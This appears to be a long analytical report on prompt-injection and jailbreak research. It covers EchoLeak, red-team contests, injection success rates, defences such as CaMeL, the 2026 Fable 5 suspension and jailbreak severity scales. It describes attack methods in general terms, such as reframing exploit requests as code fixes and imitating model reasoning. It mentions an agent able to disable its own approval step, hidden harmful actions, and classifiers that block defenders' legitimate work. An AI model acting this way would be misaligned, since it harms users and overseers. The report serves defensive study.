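Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee, and if Copilot later read that email while answering a question, it could send confidential company data to the attacker. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, points out that the attack required no click or other action from the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published it in June. Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data.

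In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published almost one flaw a day in AI coding assistants and other agents. One of them affected GitHub Copilot, which edits code on a developer's own computer. Copilot asked for approval before it ran commands, but it could also change the setting that required this approval. An attacker could exploit this by planting text in a software project, and could then take over the developer's machine. Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft at the end of June, and Microsoft released a fix about six weeks later.

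Companies do not always agree that a finding is serious. In February 2025 Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Google's Gemini save false information to its long-term memory, where it could affect later conversations. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's participation and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes. Both are reasonable grounds for thinking the attack is unlikely to succeed, but the second assumes that users read the notifications.

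These demonstrations show what an attacker could have done, but they give little evidence of how often criminals attack this way. As with chat jailbreaks, a fix can block one route without removing the underlying weakness.

### From HackAPrompt to contests against agents

The first HackAPrompt contest, in 2023, tested direct injection and involved no real actions. Participants submitted more than 600,000 prompts, trying to override a developer's instructions and make a model print a set phrase at increasingly difficult levels. The results showed that ordinary people could defeat every kind of protective instruction then in common use, though successful attacks produced only unwanted text.

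Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, which Zou and colleagues described that year, moved to agents. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Over 60,000 of these made an agent break its rules, for example by giving unauthorised access to data. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest focused on indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled a single piece of text that the agent would read. For example, participants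 had to use a fake marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply gave any sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to see only the final reply, and an agent's logs are too long for most people to check.

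Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. They worked at least sometimes against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Neither model is still current.

Because success is strictly defined, the reported success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the other criteria for success. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter did, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its reported success rate. Users are better off if they can see that something went wrong, unless the agent has already done something like send their money.

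Other features of the contest also raised the rates. Attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Their co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested, but the contest hid the models' names from participants, which removes one source of bias.

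A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One participant contributed all 63 successful versions of the most widely useful template, which worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Of the 27 general strategies the researchers identified, imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%. This result fits the evidence for role confusion.

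Dziemian and colleagues then tried attacks that had worked on one model against others. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to practise on the most robust one available.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's contest in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty on production agents, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. The bounty should be more informative about deployed products, because participants attack the agent software that companies use.

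### Rates in the autumn 2026 system cards

Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark, and Anthropic reports the results in its system cards. The September version has 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of them succeeded on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparison may not be entirely even because the Claude models had Anthropic's standard classifiers switched on, and Anthropic did not know what safeguards the other models had.

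Those attacks are fixed, so they share the weakness of any replay of old jailbreaks. Anthropic also tested with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios, and with a separate set of browser attacks by professional testers. The table shows how Fable 5.1 did against both. The extra safeguards are detectors for planted instructions and, in the browser test, a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

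| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, professional testers' attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

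Attacks on the same model therefore succeed 0.1% or 57% of the time, depending on the attacker and the task. On the fixed benchmark, computer use was the weakest area and coding was much safer, but the trained attackers did far better on coding than on computer use. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, since a real attacker could not practise on the exact scenarios and would risk detection after so many attempts. That is fair, but the 0.1% still cannot be treated as a property of the model.

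Earlier results need the same caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In the September tests, the stronger attacker broke the same model in all 40 coding scenarios, even with the detectors on. The Decoder also reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure is 4.8%, probably in part because the benchmark had gained 670 newer attacks.

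Resistance to these attacks has improved, though. According to VentureBeat, an attacker working through the screen got past Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on 17.8% of first attempts. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 was breached in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%, after 200 attempts. The difference is large, although the two tests may have used different attackers.

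The coding results also suggest that a safeguard against malicious users left ordinary users more exposed to malicious text. About 64% of requests in the harder coding test triggered Anthropic's cyber classifiers, so an older model, Opus 4.8, answered them. Every successful attack was on a request Opus 4.8 answered, and none worked on the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, the fallback models handled about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes, so attacks worked about 12% of the time on the fallback models and less than 1% of the time on Fable 5.1. The classifiers may have diverted the more dangerous attacks to the fallback models, so the models' own robustness may differ by less than these rates suggest.

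Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next release, had a different weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, with one regression. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the regression as weaker resistance to malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, so a model that has learned to distrust web pages and tool results may still trust it. Someone who copies a stranger's email into the chat is less protected than if the agent had opened the email itself.

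OpenAI's results show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. Cross reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, failing about 1 in 10,000 times, but only 97.13% of indirect injections, failing about 1 in 35 times. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that OpenAI used an internal test of connections to other services, while Anthropic used Gray Swan's tools and its own browser test.

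All of these models have newer versions or rivals. Anthropic released an upgrade in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may also be unusually resistant to attack. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on it. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim. If it is true, the other benchmarks may have become too easy.

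### Why a low rate can still be unsafe

The repeated-attempt formula describes one attacker who keeps trying one target. With indirect injection, an attacker can also try many targets once. Suppose someone emails 100,000 people whose assistants all use the same model. At a success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of compromised assistants is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 = 100.$$

Each person has only a small chance of being a victim, but the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. Agents may also read thousands of outside texts a day, so a small risk from each text can add up even within a single busy company.

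An average rate can also understate the danger, because it includes attacks that never work. An attacker can test messages on their own copy of the assistant and send only the best one. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, the attacks worked again at least half the time. A message that worked on half of the 100,000 assistants would compromise 50,000 instead of 100.

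That figure is close to a worst case. The researchers repeated each attack in an identical scenario, whereas real inboxes differ, and an email provider may notice thousands of identical messages and block them. But people who use the same product are exposed to the same weaknesses, so their risks are not independent, and thousands of incidents could occur in one day after a month with none.

### Training the model or limiting what it can do

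Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained an in-house attacker model through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the weaknesses the attacker finds to make its models more robust before wider release. Such training seems to matter more than general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to planted instructions, and models with similar scores differed greatly in resistance.

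The main advantage of training is that the agent can keep all its functions, but nobody can guarantee the result because there is always text the model has not been trained on. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view that month and advised organisations to focus on reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks.

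Detectors and action classifiers add protection without changing the model. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks text before the model acts on it and then checks the action the model is about to take. Anthropic argues that an attack must therefore defeat both layers independently. This worked very well in the browser test. But each layer is a model that an attacker can try to fool, and the detectors alone protected only two of the 38 coding scenarios from the stronger attacker.

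A different approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what it can do when that happens. The simplest way is to remove part of the dangerous combination. For example, an agent might have access to private files or to the internet, but not both. A company can also require a person to approve payments or deletions. Approval helps only if people read what they approve and, as the GitHub Copilot case showed, if the agent cannot switch off the approval step.

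More elaborate designs separate the user's instructions from outside text. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. If the user asks the agent to send a document to an address mentioned in meeting notes, the second model can extract the address but cannot add a step to the plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies rules about who may receive it.

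CaMeL restores some of the separation between commands and data that Willison wanted for language models in 2022. Its guarantees come from conventional software, so they hold even when the text the second model reads misleads it. But the agent is less flexible, because it cannot freely change its plan in response to what it finds. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That loss is small for a bank but may be unacceptable for a coding assistant, which has to read unfamiliar files before it can plan its work.

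Dziemian and colleagues call for designs like this in addition to training, because the same attacks worked on many companies' models. The evidence supports using them for payments, deletions and confidential data, since even the best-trained models failed against a persistent attacker. The case is weaker for less serious actions, and limits cannot prevent every kind of harm. A planted message could still give CaMeL's second model a false address that the rules permit, and an assistant that is allowed to mark emails as read can mark the wrong one.

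## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide whether it needs an immediate fix, a routine one or none. Companies mostly made that decision privately until June 2026, when the US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a national security matter. Anthropic thought it was minor, and the two sides had no common standard for judging it.

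### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used.

Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past some of those safeguards. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to fix insecure code rather than review it for security issues. They used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. According to Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison, they then turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, in several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

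At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 that evening.

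*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation and told AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to determine their users' nationality.

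On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the suspension.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The government said little publicly about its reasons for the directive. According to CNAS, the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and it issued the directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

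The concern was still reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. An official who learned three days after the launch that a trusted company had got past those safeguards could not tell how much further the method might go. There was also evidence that skilled testers could do more than the Amazon researchers had. CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

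Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. When it ran the same tests on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to reproduce the exploit code could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. The company also objected to the precedent, arguing that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

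The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless. Anthropic described the flaws as relatively simple, so the comparison cannot show whether the same wording would have got Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that other models miss. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find.

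Moussouris considered the requests defensive and denied that this was a jailbreak. Anthropic had shared the report with her for her assessment, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. She wrote on her own company's website that she and others had signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them.

She is right that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. But attackers can use some of the same output. In its later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch. It still agrees with the long-standing view among security professionals that responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That view is most convincing when defenders can install the fix before anyone exploits the flaw.

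On June 26, CNAS wrote that the exact severity of the jailbreak "remains contested". The controls ended four days later, but this did not resolve the question. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the closest to an outside assessment, but it comes from Anthropic's announcement and concerns the safeguards as a whole rather than this jailbreak in particular.

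Personal relations may also have mattered. Willison quotes an Axios passage in which an anonymous source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the account is accurate, a better measure of severity would have resolved only part of the dispute.

### The repair and its cost

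Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might give some information in the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, says CAISI verified the 99% figure. In its announcement, Anthropic credits CAISI only with the general judgement about the safeguards.

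Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, and it was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. So if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak's severity, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers while keeping very little from attackers. The classifier makes more sense if the jailbreak could have unlocked something Opus 4.8 cannot do, as the government feared.

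False alarms also affect people who study AI security. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author was using Fable 5 to look for recent papers on jailbreaks when the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way, arguing that software flaws do not disappear because a model refuses to look for them. The harm from false alarms depends on how much defensive work the classifiers block, which Anthropic is in the best position to measure.

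### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot eliminate them. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Software companies have long faced a similar problem with security flaws. The best-known system for ranking those flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each one a score from 0 to 10 so that companies can compare them and decide which to fix first.

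Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, with CJS-0 for findings that are only informational and CJS-1 to CJS-4 for low, medium, high and critical severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so a CJS-4 is far more than twice as bad as a CJS-2.

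The level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the answers that work.
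- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to get from the technique to a working attack. It assumes that the attacker already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

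The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak might greatly help even an expert hacker but require an expert jailbreaker to use it.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, regardless of how broad, easy or well known it is.

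*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. It assigns CJS-0 to a textbook demonstration of SQL injection, because the same material appears in ordinary tutorials.

Under these rules, the rating of the Amazon researchers' technique depends almost entirely on capability gain. If weaker models could do everything it unlocked, it is CJS-0. If it would also have unlocked vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, its other scores would matter. Some of those would probably be high, because asking a model to fix code takes little prompting skill and the press had described the method by mid-June. With the scale, Anthropic and the government would have known which fact to investigate, but they would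 still have had to run the test.

### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why the baseline matters. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a vast number of servers.

Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. In the versions of the example set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find it, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak gets a severe rating. In the present-day version, the model does the same thing, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0.

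The example also shows why the assessor needs the power to raise a level. A jailbreak that revealed only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it works for a single vulnerability, and 0 for discoverability if its discoverer had kept it confidential. Yet in 2021 that one answer could have exposed much of the internet to attack. Anthropic's first listed reason for raising a level, a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, matches this case almost exactly.

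A moving baseline makes sense if the aim is to measure what a jailbreak adds. But a severity rating then needs a date, because it may be wrong by the time someone relies on it. The baseline may move because defenders have caught up, as with Log4Shell, or because another company has released a capable model with poor safeguards. In the second case, a jailbreak gets a lower rating even though the world has become more dangerous. Each developer could then point to its competitors' models as a reason not to fix its own.

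The baseline also affects ordinary requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign categories. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available tools can find it, and high-risk if they can't. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block high-risk requests and allow many low-risk ones, except those within the safety margin. But nobody can tell which category a request belongs to until they know what vulnerabilities the code contains, so the classifier can only estimate the risk.

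### A formula for comparing techniques

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, scores them differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

All four variables run from 0 to 1. $BV$ is the share of tested vendors with at least one model that the technique breaks, and $BM$ is the share of tested models that it breaks. 0DIN caps the count at five vendors and 31 models. $RT$, or retargetability, is the share of test subjects on which the technique works. $FD$, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, based on how detailed, correct and plausible they are.

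Suppose a technique works on models from three of five vendors ($BV = 0.6$), on half of all the models tested ($BM = 0.5$) and on four of five subjects ($RT = 0.8$), and that the answers average 70 out of 100 for quality ($FD = 0.7$). Its score is

$$10 \times (0.15 + 0.075 + 0.24 + 0.21) = 6.75.$$

The formula is easy to apply and check, which is useful when a bounty programme has to compare many submissions. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven automated modules that score the quality of answers in different harm categories, so two people who score the same reply should get the same result.

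However, the formula has no term for what an attacker could already do. A technique that gets a model to repeat widely available information can score as high as one that reveals something new. The jailbreak in the Log4Shell example would score the same in 2021 as today if it worked equally well on the same models.

Adding the terms also produces some strange rankings. A technique that works on every model and every subject but gives worthless answers ($FD = 0$, with the other variables at 1) scores 7.0, more than the technique in the example above. 0DIN's entry rules would exclude this case, because a reply has to reach 70% or 80% on one of 0DIN's standard tests to qualify for a bounty. But the formula also undervalues a jailbreak that works on only one model. A jailbreak that gets perfect answers on every subject from one model out of 31 scores about 6.5, even if that model is the most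 capable in the world.

0DIN requires a technique to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it found those companies' models too willing to break their own content rules. The rule is sensible, but it depends on 0DIN's judgement and needs updating as the models change.

A count of working jailbreaks is an even weaker measure of severity. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short, so 11 is a minimum and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Even a complete count would not show whether any of the jailbreaks unlocked something dangerous.

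### What the scales leave out

CNAS proposes a third set of criteria, for the government to use. **Universality** is the range of requests a jailbreak works on. **Depth** is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting content is, given what is already available. **Diffusion** is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS does not turn these into a numerical score.

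| Factor | Anthropic's CJS scale | 0DIN's formula | CNAS's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | No | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Breadth | Retargetability | Universality |
| Quality of the answers | Part of capability gain | Fidelity | No separate criterion |
| Number of companies affected | No | Yes, with the largest weight after $RT$ and $FD$ | No |
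| Whether it works in long agent tasks | No separate axis | No | Depth |
| How easily others can obtain it | Discoverability | No | Diffusion |
| What the deployed model can access | No | No | No |

The CJS scale also covers only cybersecurity. It would need different tests for biological or chemical weapons, where the model's output is much harder to check. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of its cyber classifiers, although the Russian cybercriminal who jailbroke Gemini combined hacking with cryptocurrency fraud.

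The last row of the table matters most for agents. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems. The same jailbreak could cause embarrassment in the first case and serious damage in the second. A developer can't assess the potential harm for every customer, so companies that use the model would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that many would, because most companies never made the equivalent adjustment for software flaws.

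None of the three includes evidence that attackers are using the jailbreak, either, so a jailbreak's rating can stay low while criminals use it every day. CVSS has the same gap. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores. Anthropic does consider active use when deciding how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, and it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms such a case.

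### Who should do the scoring

In practice the developer usually decides. It has the logs, the model without its safeguards and the staff to run comparisons, and it can act on the result immediately. But it also has a commercial interest in a low rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute the severity of reports even from FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release, and decide on their own when to update safeguards. With a published scale, a developer would at least have to say which part of an assessment it disputes.

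Government is the obvious alternative when a jailbreak may threaten national security. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for collecting reports, reproducing each attack, testing it on other companies' models and assessing its severity. The response could be a patch, identity checks for users or, in the worst case, withdrawal of the model. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers would be likely to target. Testing other companies' models would have been especially valuable in June, because Anthropic's whole case rested on a comparison it had made itself.

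*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Such tests could provide the baseline for judging capability gain, but they do not rate individual jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and says it will notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak, though it still decides which jailbreaks are significant.

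Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent standards body maintain the scale. People will doubt a scale that AI companies maintain for their own models, just as they would doubt one that software vendors maintained for their own flaws. The article recommends OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, which is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as government agencies, so the companies would have less influence over the scale, but still some.

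Companies have moved fastest so far. On November 10, 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the AI industry, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

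The Forum could extend such a scale to more companies. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had not named Meta or OpenAI among the partners for its own draft. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, the members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and they could use it to exchange ratings.

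A company can be a member without having adopted the proposal, and members must agree on the baseline as well as the scale for their ratings to match. SpaceXAI was not on Meserole's list. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the company's Grok 4.5 was one of the two models jailbroken for under $300 in FAR.AI's tests. When a capable model is that cheap to jailbreak, an attacker gains less capability from jailbreaking any other.

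## How do researchers justify this work, and what limits do they set?

People who look for jailbreaks often start for reasons that have little to do with how serious the flaws are. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* draws on interviews with 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. More than half attacked language models just for fun, and one asked whether it needed a purpose.

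The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others. The interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not men, but only four of them agreed to an interview.

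Curiosity was another common motive. One person described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Between seven and thirteen interviewees also worried about harm, and a similar number mentioned getting credit or attention for sharing a good result. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Another wanted software developers to know that prompt injection made some applications too risky to build. A few did the work professionally, and one hoped to be hired for it. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, found the same playfulness a few months later.

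The study describes this activity as non-malicious, but its method made any other finding unlikely. It recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and it acknowledges that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime. The interviews also took place before the large bounties and contests, so money may be a stronger motive now.

Whether the work is justified depends on more than the researcher's motives. Someone who jailbreaks models only for fun may find a serious flaw, and sincere worry does not prevent a researcher from publishing something dangerous.

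### Checking what developers claim

The most common justification is that someone other than the developer should test its safety claims, because developers have a commercial interest in favourable results and their customers cannot see most of the tests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's two years of work with most of the frontier developers, Xander Davies reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking frontier models, but also said that dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder. Developers and jailbreakers might each be tempted to publicise only the finding that suits them.

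One outside test is not always enough. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026. By August, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a universal jailbreak had got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

The main objection is that publishing jailbreaks helps attackers. The techniques that FAR.AI used to break Grok and Gemini came mostly from public sources, so a criminal could have collected them too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because others could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer blocks it. A reader made a similar complaint to one interviewee in the 2022–23 study, telling him that he was turning jailbreaks into a new craze by publicising them. No other interviewee mentioned negative feedback.

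Jailbreakers can reply that attackers would find the same techniques themselves. This is plausible for simple techniques, because most of the interviewees who did not work on professional red teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and a determined criminal could do the same. It is much less plausible for the universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounty trials, which took testers many hours to find. Publishing one of those would save an attacker most of the work.

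The need for outside checks justifies attacking the model and showing the result to someone who can verify it, but that need alone doesn't justify publishing the jailbreak prompt.

### Whether a demonstrated flaw gets repaired

A developer cannot deliberately fix a flaw that it does not know about. Anthropic, for example, introduced a new classifier for Fable 5 after receiving a report of a flaw. But researchers cannot make a developer act on their reports. When Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

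A longer-running case concerns Inception, a technique that relies on fictional scenarios. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a notice about Inception and a second technique. Both affected several companies' products (*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, 2025). In July 2026 Kuszmar (2026), in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, described several weaknesses that affected nearly all major models.

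iGuRu.gr reports what appears to be the same researcher's later complaint about Anthropic. He had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked his reports as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market flotation, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. If he is right, this is a worse failure than missing a reworded attack. The fix may have worked at first and then failed to carry over to a newer model, but the account comes from one side of the dispute and does not settle what happened.

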